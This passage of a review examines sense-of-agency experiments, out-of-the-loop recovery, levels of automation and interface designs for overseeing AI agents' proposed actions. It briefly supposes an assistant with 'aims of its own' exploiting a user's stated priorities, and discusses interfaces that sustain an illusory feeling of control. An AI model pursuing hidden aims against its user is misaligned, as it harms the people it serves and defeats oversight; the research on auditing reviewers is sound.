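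If the critics are right, weaker binding under automation might only mean that the operator saw a looser connection between two events. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* suggests a third possibility, that controlling when something happens may be enough to produce binding, and leaves open whether binding is linked to agency. A person who clicks "approve" without reading controls only the timing, so on that account they could show binding too.

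Other influences make the scores harder to interpret. In *It's Not My Fault*, binding was weaker when an action led to a negative outcome such as losing money. In *Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency*, exposing people to the idea that they lack free will weakened binding but didn't change their ratings, so the two measures can differ for the same person.

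### Automating a task one step at a time

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures in a simulated flight. Thirteen people from the French aerospace lab, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, watched a plane follow its route until another aircraft got in the way. Avoiding it required choosing a new heading, dialing it in and engaging it, and the automation took over these steps one by one.

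| Condition | Choose the heading | Dial it in | Engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Machine | Person | Person |
| 3 | Machine | Machine | Person |
| 4 | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Participants then received a message stating whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. It came 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the heading was engaged, and participants estimated this delay. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

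With each function the machine took over, the estimates grew longer and the ratings fell, both signs of a weaker sense of control. The level of automation explained 69% of the variation in the estimates and 79% in the ratings (partial eta squared of 0.69 and 0.79), after the analysis had set aside stable differences between people and the effect of the delay. These effects are very large, though 13 people are too few to estimate their size precisely. At the shortest delay, automation had no clear effect on the estimates.

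Condition 3 resembles approving a proposed action, since the new heading took effect only when the participant pressed the button. Participants felt more strongly that they had caused the manoeuvre than when they only watched, but less strongly than when they also dialled in the heading.

Berberian and colleagues also found an average correlation of −0.84 between the two measures within each person. They take this as support for using binding to measure agency, but each correlation is calculated from four points, one per condition. If automation lengthens the estimates and lowers the ratings, the two will correlate strongly even if they are otherwise unrelated.

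The ratings may also just accurately reflect who did what. The estimates might differ because people who have just chosen a heading and turned a wheel are busier than those who have been watching, which could change how long a second or two seems. Participants in condition 4 also had no key press to time, so they judged the delay from a light and a sound.

### When assistance raises felt control

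Continuous control can give a different result. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), people used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably across a screen. The computer secretly reduced the cursor's distance from the centre by a fixed percentage. With 90% automation, a cursor that would have been 10 millimetres off centre appeared 1 millimetre off.

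This is the blending rule applied to positions:

cursor = (1 − α) × joystick position + α × centre of the bar

In some trials α was negative, so the computer enlarged the errors. Two groups of 30 people each tried six levels and rated their control on a seven-point scale after every trial. The middle column shows how far the person's input moved the cursor when the same joystick movement would have shifted an unassisted cursor by 10 millimetres.

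| Automation (α) | Movement due to the person | Felt control, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| −66% | 16.6 mm | Lower |
| −33% | 13.3 mm | No clear difference |
| 33% | 6.7 mm | Higher |
| 66% | 3.4 mm | No clear difference |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | 2 to 1 mm | No clear difference |
| 95% | 0.5 mm | Lower |
| 100% | None | Lower |

With some help, people felt more in control although they had less influence. Felt control dropped below the unassisted level only somewhere between 90% and 95% automation. The effect of automation level on felt control had a partial eta squared of 0.29 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second, much smaller than in the flight simulator. Where ratings showed no clear difference, there may still have been a small drop, which could easily go undetected with groups of 30.

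People's ratings of their own performance kept rising with automation, with effect sizes of 0.80 and 0.72. From −66% to 66%, people who thought they had performed better generally also felt more in control. Above that range, the relationship became weakly negative.

Nobody had told the participants about the automation, but people may feel more in control even when they know about it. Ueda and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues in which people used two keys to move a dot into a square. When the computer stopped the dot from moving away from the square, people did better and felt more in control, although some of their key presses had no effect. Inoue and colleagues later found the same result in people who knew about the assistance.

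### When assistance lowers it

Collier and colleagues found the opposite with a real robot arm. Their 24 participants used a joystick to bring the gripper to an object, while software blended their commands with its own. The weight given to the software's commands, α, affected only the direction of movement. The arm moved only when the person used the joystick, which also set the speed. So even at α = 1, the person could stop the arm but not steer it.

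The agency ratings come from the first of the study's two parts. Each person grasped a small can in five pairs of trials without knowing how much assistance they had. After each pair, they said which trial had more assistance, then rated their control over the second trial. Across the five pairs, the second trials covered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% assistance.

Participants reported feeling less in control as assistance rose, on all four statements. Based on the test statistics that Collier and colleagues report, the level of assistance accounts for 43% to 65% of the variation in the ranked answers, depending on the statement. Most of the drop came between 25% and 75% assistance. Ratings didn't differ clearly between 0% and 25%, or between 75% and 100%.

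Assistance also shortened the arm's path, and the study used path length to measure performance. Across the 120 rated trials, path length and felt control had a correlation of 0.52, with longer paths rated higher. Part of this correlation comes from the study's design, because the machine always aimed straight at the object and giving it more weight was bound to shorten the path. Since assistance affected both the path and the feeling of control, the correlation isn't evidence that steering badly makes people feel in control. In some trials with high assistance, the path was nearly straight and the rating was still above neutral.

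In the second part, participants set the assistance themselves with a dial while grasping a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The dial started at 50%, and the average setting was at or near 50% in 54% of the 192 trials. Participants didn't touch the dial during the movement in two-thirds of trials, so many settings may reflect the starting point more than a preference. Collier and colleagues suspect using the dial took too much attention. Still, participants chose no assistance in about 5% of trials and close to full assistance in about 20%, so losing felt control evidently didn't deter everyone.

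Feeling in control can matter more to people who rely on an assistive device. Collier and colleagues describe a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm either manually or fully automatically. The automatic mode took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. Collier and colleagues caution that their own results may not apply to disabled users, who may experience agency differently.

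### Why the results differ

One theory of agency holds that people compare what they see with what they expected, and feel that they caused it if the two match. Ueda and colleagues combine this with a second idea, that people also draw on other clues, such as how well they are doing. Their participants couldn't see where the cursor would have gone without help. At 33% automation, the mismatch was hard to notice and the good result was obvious, so participants credited themselves. At 95%, they stopped crediting themselves because the cursor stayed almost on target whatever they did.

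People using the robot arm could see the mismatch when they pushed left to go around something and the arm went straight ahead. They also had less reason to welcome the help, because a shorter path to a can is a smaller gain than staying on a moving target. The autopilot in the flight simulator took over whole steps, so the person had no action of their own to credit for the result.

This explanation fits all three experiments, but none of them tested it against alternatives. The experiments also differed in their tasks, their measures and what people knew about the assistance. A better test would give people a grasping task that they usually fail unaided, and show half of them an arrow indicating which way they are pushing. If visible mismatch lowers the feeling of control, assistance should raise that feeling in people who don't see the arrow and lower it in people who do.

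### More options without more influence

Option selection also raises the question of whether a longer list makes people feel more in control. Barlas and Obhi's participants could press one assigned button, any of three, or any of seven. Every button produced the same tone, so the choice had no effect on the outcome.

| Buttons allowed | Total binding | Judged gap between press and tone (true gap: 200 ms) |
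|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 ms | 107 ms |
| 3 | 30 ms | 72 ms |
| 7 | 67 ms | 74 ms |

Binding rose with the number of buttons, but only the difference between seven buttons and one was statistically significant. That comparison used a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference in one direction only. The result would have narrowly missed the usual cut-off in a two-tailed test.

The right-hand column, calculated from Barlas and Obhi's reported averages, raises another doubt. When a tone followed, people judged the gap to be about the same with three buttons as with seven. The extra binding with seven came from the trials without a tone, in which people judged their presses to have happened unusually early. The study also collected no ratings, so it can't show that anyone felt more in control.

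In *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, Barlas and Kopp (2018) had 22 people press an arrow key, choosing from one to four options, and rate how much control they felt. After each press, an arrow appeared on the screen, matching the key half the time at random. Average felt control rose from 3.32 out of 6 with one option to 3.87 with four, and the estimated delay between press and arrow fell from 432 to 407 milliseconds.

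With four options, the choice had a little influence. If the three wrong arrows were equally common, the choice conveyed about 0.2 bits, compared with 2 bits if the arrow had always matched. But felt control depended much more on whether the outcome matched the key than on how many keys people could choose from. It averaged 4.40 after a match and 2.80 after a mismatch.

So a planner that shows seven nearly identical handle grasps might make its user feel more in control than one that shows a single grasp, even though the user still can't choose a grasp on the rim. This is an extrapolation, because in both experiments the researchers set the options and people had nothing to read or compare. A commander who has to compare 300 strike plans may well feel less in control than one who has to compare three.

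### A robot that its user has taught

People can also feel in control of a machine that acts alone if they helped decide how it acts. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four versions of a household robot. Participants watched a 90-second video of the robot, read a short description of each version and rated how much control they would expect to feel, from 1 to 5. The scores below come from a statistical model the researchers fitted to these ratings.

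| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user operates it remotely | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it by demonstration, and it then acts alone | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer programs it, and it acts alone | 1.5 |
| A professional operates it remotely | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the professional |

Involving a third party lowered the score more than autonomy did. When a third party was in charge, the score was almost the same whether that person had programmed the robot or was steering it.

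The user-taught robot preserved more of the feeling of control than the manufacturer's robot did, but its score of 2.5 was still below the middle of the scale. It was also described as letting a dissatisfied user take over with a controller, which the manufacturer's robot did not. The manufacturer's robot could start some chores without a command. The higher score may therefore come partly from being able to correct the robot or decide when it starts, and not only from having taught it.

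People wanted more control when mistakes would be more serious. For watering plants and fetching mail, most preferred one of the two robots that acted alone. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication, most wanted to operate the robot themselves. These preferences don't show that people would make fewer mistakes by operating the robot, and some participants ranked the user-operated robot lower because they doubted their ability to operate it.

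### Felt control and actual control

The experiment closest to the "approve" button with a wiring fault is in Nakashima and Kumada (2022), *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*. Participants pressed a key to brake a moving circle near a goal. They knew that in some trials the circle would stop by itself whatever they did. This was true of 86% of trials, and in half of those the circle flashed white when they pressed the key. Participants felt more in control of stopping the circle when it flashed, although the flash had nothing to do with the stopping.

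An interface that responds promptly to every click could have the same effect. Nakashima and Kumada treat this as a goal in *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation* (2020), and ask how to maintain the feeling of control "illusorily" when a machine is in control. That may be harmless in a game, but in a system that relies on a person to catch errors, it would hide the fact that the person can't catch them.

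Skill can produce the same gap. Collier and colleagues propose that software could estimate one part of felt control during a movement from the angle between the person's push and the arm's direction, since trials with larger angles had lower ratings. If someone aims 30 degrees away from the goal and both commands are equally strong, the arm's direction differs from their push by 15 degrees at α = 0.5 and by 30 degrees at α = 1. But for someone who always aims straight at the goal, the angle is zero at every level of assistance, so they would seem fully in control at α = 1 even though they couldn't steer the arm anywhere else.

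People can also feel less in control while their actual control stays the same or grows. At −66% automation, Ueda's participants moved the cursor further with each push than unaided, but they felt less in control because the cursor kept missing. In *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency*, putting people into a detached mental state lowered both their ratings and their binding, with no machine involved.

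*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes a study in which people had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. The same might be true of people who instruct an AI agent, even though their instructions largely determine what it does.

### Why neither measure can certify oversight

Suppose a company wants to prove that its staff oversee an AI agent, and reports that they rate their control at 6 out of 7. They may have given that rating because they catch the agent's mistakes, because the agent usually does what they want, or because the screen responds whenever they click. If the agent improves, the rating may rise even if the staff have stopped reading its proposals.

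Binding is harder to fake, but the experiments compare averages between conditions and don't establish how many milliseconds of binding a person who is in control should show. Individuals also vary too much for a single score to mean a lot. In Barlas and Obhi's experiment, the standard deviations between people ranged from 62 to 143 milliseconds, while the largest difference in average binding between conditions was about 55 milliseconds. Even a reliable score would show at most that the person connected their click with what followed, not whether they would have refused a harmful action.

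Finding that out requires harmful proposals, such as the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its paid testers. The company could then compare reviewers' ratings of control with the errors they catch to see how far the feeling is wrong. If reviewers who catch one planted error in ten feel as much in control as those who catch nine, the company learns that the feeling doesn't reflect how many errors they catch, which neither the ratings nor the binding could have shown alone.

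## Recovery when the automation fails

A reviewer who notices that the machine has gone wrong may have to find a better action than the one on the screen, or take over the whole job within seconds. People take over more slowly, or less well, after automation has removed them from a task, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Someone who has spent the past hour choosing a robot's grasps from a menu may therefore do worse than someone who has spent it steering the robot.

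### What a person who only selects may lack

Suppose the planner crashes while the robot arm is reaching for the cup, and control passes to the joystick. A person who had been steering knows where the hand is, how fast it is moving and how close the milk jug is, while a person who tapped the option "by the handle" and looked away has to work this out before taking over. If that takes three seconds and the arm keeps moving at 20 centimetres a second, the hand travels 60 centimetres.

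Users may also be out of practice with the joystick. After a year of choosing from the menu, they are good at that, but they may not have used the joystick since the arm arrived.

A different problem arises when the planner keeps running but every grasp it highlights is bad. The person then has to think of their own grasp, which choosing from a list has given them no reason to do. In one of Layton's flight-planning cases, most pilots who could get a finished route never worked out another. A better display could show the person where the hand is, and regular drills could keep them in practice, but neither would give them a grasp to use.

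Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* gives two examples from aviation. The crew of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific didn't realise that an engine was gradually failing, because the autopilot was compensating for it. When the autopilot stopped compensating, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the pilots recovered it. In 1987, an airliner crashed on take-off at Detroit, and only one person aboard survived. The crew hadn't set the flaps and slats correctly, and the automatic warning they relied on had failed.

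The 747 crew found out that they had to take over, but the Detroit crew got no such signal. Most experiments on recovery resemble the 747 case, because the researchers switch the automation off and leave the participant in charge.

### Ten ways to divide one task

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment that used ten levels of automation to test how different kinds of help affect recovery. Kaber and Endsley also appear to describe this experiment.

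| Level | Generates options | Selects | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Machine |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Machine |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Machine |
| 7. Rigid system | Machine | Person | Machine |
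| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Machine | Machine |
| 9. Supervisory control | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| 10. Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Monitoring is the fourth function. The person does it alone at level 1, the machine does it alone at level 10, and both do it at every other level.

The rigid system is the strict form of option selection, since the person may choose only from the machine's list. Decision support differs from the rigid system only in letting the person add options, and supervisory control differs from it only in having the machine make the choice. Researchers can therefore change one function at a time by comparing neighbouring levels, whereas many comparisons of menus and joysticks change several at once.

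Thirty students did a task that resembled a simple video game, in which boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. Participants earned rewards for eliminating boxes, but not for partly eliminating them, and received a penalty for each box that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate, so participants needed a strategy for which to deal with first.

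Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to do everything by hand for one minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked the student what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next. They used the answers to measure *situation awareness*, a person's knowledge of the current state of a system and where it is heading.

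Thirty students did four trials each, for a total of 120, or 12 per level if the researchers divided them evenly. Only six of those 12 would have included failures, so the experiment could easily have missed modest differences between levels.

### Which kind of help made recovery worse

Help with carrying out the task was the most useful while the automation worked. Students handled considerably more boxes under action support and batch processing than under manual control.

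After a failure, students who had been using batch processing or automated decision making took longest to regain control and dealt with fewer boxes by hand. Both levels of automation involved lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggest that planning ahead drew the students' attention away from what was happening on the screen then.

Under batch processing, the students generated every option and made every choice themselves. They had only stopped carrying out their decisions one at a time, yet this slowed their recovery when the computer stopped. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that people recover badly because automation has replaced their thinking.

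Students using the rigid system, who chose the next box from the machine's list, did not perform significantly differently from those under supervisory control, where the machine chose from its own options. Their influence over which box went next had no detectable benefit. The task may explain this. The researchers had fixed what each box was worth, so the students had no preferences of their own to apply, and they knew nothing that the computer didn't.

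Students dealt with fewer boxes when they generated options jointly with the computer, possibly because thinking up a strategy alongside it overloaded them. But the systems rank differently by how many boxes reached the centre. That number was lowest with the rigid system and automated decision making, although automated decision making also used joint generation.

#### Higher awareness without better recovery

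Students reported a lower workload and understood the situation better when the computer made or shared in the choice, even under full automation, where they only watched. Choosing apparently took time they could otherwise have spent looking at the boxes. These results on awareness don't fit a simple account of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who do less know less about the situation and therefore recover worse.

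Automated decision making produced better understanding but one of the two worst recoveries, so people can know which boxes matter without being ready to deal with them.

The gain in awareness was also narrow. Scores differed significantly between levels only on questions about what the situation meant, not on those about what was on the screen or what would happen next. Watching may be easier in a ten-minute game with frequent interruptions than on an eight-hour shift when nothing goes wrong.

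An earlier experiment fits the simple account better. According to MITRE, an American research organisation, Endsley and Kiris (1995) compared manual control, decision support, two kinds of semi-automatic system and full automation. People who had been using full automation performed worst after the automation failed.

Every failure in the box experiment was a complete breakdown that returned the participant to manual control, and none was a list that left out the right box. The experiment therefore tested two of the difficulties that a menu user faces, lost awareness and the switch back to acting, but not whether someone using a rigid system can think of an option that is missing from the list.

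### Pilots who kept the trigger

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested whether it helps to leave a person the last step. Twelve pilots in a simulator followed a flight path, watched five lights and four gauges, and dealt with targets on the ground. They always did the first two jobs themselves.

In the fully automated version of the targeting job, the computer found each target, identified it and fired the right weapon. In the partly automated version, the computer did everything except fire. The pilot had to check the target and the weapon before releasing it, which is a form of approval.

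Keeping the trigger had mixed effects on the pilots' other jobs. They responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average when they approved each shot, compared with 3.81 seconds when the computer fired by itself, but they followed the flight path more accurately when it did. Both differences only just reached statistical significance. Hancock also reports average path errors of 1.19 for manual control and 1.37 with automation, which would mean that automation made flying worse. The rest of the paper reports that automation improved flying, so the size of that improvement is unclear.

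Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of weapons release. The results partly support this, but a designer who cared more about the flight path could draw the opposite conclusion.

In each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target. The pilots watching the fully automated version almost always noticed, and only one miscounted the targets that the computer had destroyed correctly, though they knew beforehand that Hancock would ask for this number and there were only six targets to count. Their awareness was good, but by the time they noticed the mistake, the weapon had already been released and they could not correct it.

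The experiment never made a pilot take over targeting in the middle of an automated trial, so it shows how ready pilots were while the automation was running but can't show how well they would have recovered if it had failed.

### Eighteen experiments together

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, discuss a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) of 18 experiments that each compared different amounts of automation. For each experiment, Onnasch's team calculated a rank correlation between the amount of automation and the result. The correlation is +1 if the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 if it fell with every increase, and 0 if there was no consistent direction.

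| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to help while it worked and to hurt when it failed. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall further. The correlation for workload narrowly missed statistical significance.

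The results behind these averages differ greatly between tasks. One of the experiments, by Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000), used a telerobot, a robot that a person operates from a distance. More automation tended to improve normal performance (+0.32) and reduce workload (−0.78), but also to worsen recovery (−0.41) and awareness (−0.63). In the experiment with the moving boxes, awareness rose with automation (+0.60), and recovery had almost no correlation with it (+0.03). Kaber and Endsley worked on both experiments, so a difference between research groups is unlikely to explain the different results.

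The meta-analysis also compared the four stages of automation and found that failures do more harm once the system goes beyond analysing information to selecting an action. By this division, a robot arm system that proposes a grasp is riskier when it fails than one that only marks the cup and shows which way its handle points.

Six experiments compared systems on either side of that boundary. The correlation was +0.68 with normal performance and −0.90 with recovery. The recovery figure seems to rest on only two of the six experiments, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both. The boundary is plausible, and it agrees with the battlefield experiment in which an unranked list misled people less than a recommendation did. Other researchers still need to test it on other tasks.

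Option selection is also hard to place on either side of the boundary, because the person still makes the choice. In the meta-analysis, any help with choosing counts as past the boundary, whether the machine does some or all of the choosing, so the averages can't show whether people who pick from a list recover better than people who only watch.

### Do the levels predict anything in a real plant?

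Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results apply to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. A student can learn to eliminate boxes in an hour, whereas a nuclear operator has years of training, works in a crew and follows written procedures. The plant also contains many automatic devices that don't fit on a single scale.

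They also report that people who build automation have found the levels unhelpful. Several airlines first defined levels in their policies for pilots, according to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The airlines later dropped the rigid definitions because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations that have no simple order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone there found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

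In one experiment, licensed operators ran a realistic nuclear plant simulator with four levels of automated procedures. More automation made no clear difference to normal performance or workload, but it greatly improved the operators' awareness.

This is good evidence that awareness doesn't always fall as automation rises, but weaker evidence about recovery. Jamieson and Skraaning's table covers five experiments with non-students, including their own, and only one has a result for performance after the person took over. That experiment, with air traffic controllers, found no effect. One null result is weak evidence that experts avoid the lumberjack effect, though the evidence that they are subject to it is no stronger.

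Kaber accepts that the experiments disagree but still defends the levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning report that he finds them handy and thinks researchers shouldn't discard the best tool they can offer designers before they have a replacement. As a remedy, Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, calls for descriptions of how people respond to the various levels, which designers could build into more detailed frameworks. His original paper opened a journal issue on whether research methods had fallen behind automated vehicles, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

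Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a tool with poor predictions isn't handy, and that more detail won't help if the underlying concept is wrong. Both sides have a point, because they want to use the levels for different purposes. The ten-level table shows clearly who does what, and it suggested comparisons that researchers might not otherwise have made. But it didn't predict the results. Recovery was worst at levels 3 and 8, which a designer couldn't have inferred from the level numbers.

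Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the lumberjack effect directly with expert operators in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) and concluded that it was absent. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation, the measures and the results couldn't support so strong a conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their view.

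Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. A planner that crashes, a planner that proposes a bad grasp and a sensor that gives the wrong position for the cup place different demands on the operator. To learn how operators will recover, a designer has to test the failures the system is likely to have with the people who will run it.

### Sharing or trading the steering

In cars, the choice partly concerns how often a driver has to take over. De Winter and colleagues (2023) present it as a debate between shared control and traded control, where the driver and machine take turns.

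The argument for shared control is that the driver keeps steering, so they feel any disagreement with the automation through the wheel as it begins, and they stay in practice. A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres a second. If a driver who has been reading needs seven seconds to take over, the car travels about 210 metres in that time. A driver who is already steering might respond within one second, or about 30 metres.

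The case for trading control rather than sharing it is that sharing gives the driver little rest and leaves human mistakes in the system for the whole journey. A driver sharing control may also let the wheel steer itself while their hands rest on it, which would leave them out of the loop without a planned, safe handover.

Which arrangement is safer depends on how often the machine hands over control and how often the handover goes wrong. Suppose shared control leads to 2 crashes per million kilometres and a machine driving alone causes 0.5.

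| The machine hands over every | Handovers per million km | Trading is safer if fewer than this share end in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 1,000 | 0.15% |
| 10,000 km | 100 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 km | 10 | 15% |

These crash rates are invented, but they show why the two sides can disagree without either making a mistake. Someone who expects machines that rarely need help will favour trading, and someone who expects frequent handovers will favour sharing. The calculation leaves out the possibility that drivers handle each handover worse as handovers become rarer.

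The usual scale of driving automation, from the engineering body SAE International, doesn't help with this choice. As Jamieson and Skraaning point out, it leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. Lane-keeping assistance is the most familiar example of shared steering.

Designers can also keep trading control but try to hold the driver's attention between handovers. Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter (2018), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, sort the proposed methods into six areas.

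### Losing the skill to take over

Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year in a car that hands over control once every 100,000 kilometres would take over about once every seven years. Attention alone wouldn't make up for that lack of practice. The more reliable the machine, the fewer chances a person has to learn what to do when it fails.

Pilots show some signs of this. MITRE cites a 2006 study by Young, Fanjoy and Suckow, which found that pilots who use automation have weaker manual flying skills and a less effective cross-check (regularly comparing the instruments). But if the pilots could choose how much automation to use, those less confident at flying by hand may have used it more, in which case the automation would not have caused all of the difference.

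A better test would measure the same people's unaided work before and after several months of supervising a machine, and compare them with a similar group who kept doing the job themselves. It could also test separately whether people can still do the task well and whether they can still recognise bad work. People who approve the actions of AI agents need to recognise bad work every day. A programmer who has stopped writing installation scripts may be slower to repair one after the agent breaks it, and may also be less likely to spot a harmful line before approving it.

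## Ways to give the person more control over proposed actions

Practice could help a programmer who is getting worse at spotting harmful commands, but a designer can also change what the programmer does before a command runs. Each remedy below restores a different part of the control that is missing from a plain approval prompt.

| Remedy | What the person gets back |
|---|---|
| State priorities before seeing any options | Influence over which options the machine generates |
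| Edit the plan or add to it | A way to get something the machine didn't propose |
| See evidence for and against each option, with no recommendation | A judgement that doesn't start from the machine's answer |
| Answer before the machine does | A view of their own to compare with the machine's |
| Approve a plan in stages | A chance to correct it before later steps build on a mistake |
| Interrupt or undo | Correction during and after the action |

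### Stating priorities first

In the agenda-setter model, whoever writes the proposal gets most of the benefit, so it makes sense for the person to step in before the proposal is written. Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, in *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, tried this with a cockpit assistant that finds a new route or airport when the weather turns bad. Before the assistant shows any routes, the pilot ranks three aims: passenger comfort, the airline's profit and the pilot's own "cognitive comfort". The screen shows safety separately, as a grey bar fixed at 100%, so no ranking can lower it.

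The assistant came in three versions:

- Decision support offered three routes that served the pilot's first priority.
- The cooperative version offered a single route for minor threats and otherwise worked like decision support.
- The collaborative version offered two routes. One spread any loss on the lower priorities as evenly as possible, and the other weighed that loss against the gain on the first priority.

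Hentati and colleagues had six pilots talk through a mock-up of a flight from Marseille to Munich in four kinds of weather. With so few pilots, the researchers looked for trends and ran no statistical tests. The pilots liked the version with three routes best. When the assistant showed one route, they decided quickly, and the researchers suspect that some accepted it simply because it was offered, even if it wasn't the best one for them. Stating priorities evidently doesn't solve the problems of a single proposal.

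The pilots also had trouble understanding "cognitive comfort", though they understood the other two aims well. A person can't use a priority to steer the machine without knowing what the machine will do with it. The lower-ranked aims may also have little effect on the routes. A full ranking of three aims can carry 2.6 bits of information, but if only the first priority affects the routes, it carries at most 1.6.

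Every version asked the pilots for their priorities, so the study can't show whether asking improved their choices. And telling a machine what you will accept is risky if it has aims of its own, as the storage assistant does.

### Questions and editable plans

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* describes a planning mode that Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built for an AI agent in Microsoft Excel. The agent first asks about anything unclear, then shows a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. The user can add, delete, reorder or rewrite steps, or use the chat to ask for changes. The agent can read the workbook but can't change it until the user presses a button to execute the plan.

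In February 2026, 24 regular spreadsheet users each did one task with the planning mode and a similar one with an agent that started work immediately. Some made a household budget and a personal schedule, while others picked a holiday and a film from large tables of data.

| | With a plan | Without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| New requirements per person | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Share given in answer to the agent's questions | 37% | 1% |
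| Share given after seeing the agent's edits | 10% | 35% |
| Turns spent refining the result | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Time on the task | 10.4 min | 8.8 min |

Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, but only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only two edited its steps directly. So most of what the planning mode added came from the questions. Still, 14 participants praised being able to edit the plan, and participants preferred the planning mode on almost every measure of creativity and collaboration, including how well they could steer the agent.

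The finished workbooks were much the same in both modes, probably because people told the agent about as much in each, only earlier with a plan (see the first row of the table). The timing hardly matters in a spreadsheet, because the user can fix an unwanted chart with a one-sentence instruction. It would matter far more for a payment or an email, so this experiment may understate the value of planning for actions that are hard to reverse.

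The preference is less certain. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial for the planning mode may have affected the ratings, because it also covered the mode's extra buttons. They work at Microsoft, which has since released the feature.

People edit more when they already know something is wrong. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes eight sessions in which people trying to fix teams of AI agents made 24 edits to the messages that directed the agents. Some edits made an instruction more specific, some gave the agents an easier plan, and others changed the plan's goal. After each edit, the person could run the agents again and see whether they got further. The spreadsheet users had not yet seen a failure when the plan first appeared.

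Editing also has to be easy. If moving a trip by a day means rewriting six steps by hand, many people will probably keep the original date. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) adds two kinds of edit to the standard ones: feedback on a chosen part of the plan and high-level changes to its structure.

### Evidence without a recommendation

An editable plan still starts from the machine's answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that for some decisions the machine shouldn't recommend an answer at all. He illustrates this with two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Of more than 100 people surveyed at a talk, only three preferred Bluster.

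Miller calls the second approach *evaluative AI*. He argues that a recommendation fixes people's attention on one answer and makes them judge both the situation and the machine's reasoning about it at once. He proposes evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when the person is accountable and has time to explore, not for every decision.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version that calculates the weight of each piece of evidence:

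weight = log [P(evidence | option) / P(evidence | any other option)]

Suppose 40% of low-priced houses are old, compared with 10% of other houses. Being old then has a weight of log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of "low". If 15% of low-priced houses have a fireplace and 30% of the others do, having a fireplace has a weight of about −0.7, which counts against "low". The sum of the weights is reliable only if the pieces of evidence are independent, an assumption built into the experiment's model.

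In the experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

| What people saw | Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | Gave a different answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% |
| That evidence, with the answer hidden | 54% | 41% |
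| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53% | 24% |

People who saw evidence about every price copied fewer of the model's mistakes than those who saw its answer. They also estimated the likelihood of each price slightly more accurately and took no longer to do the task.

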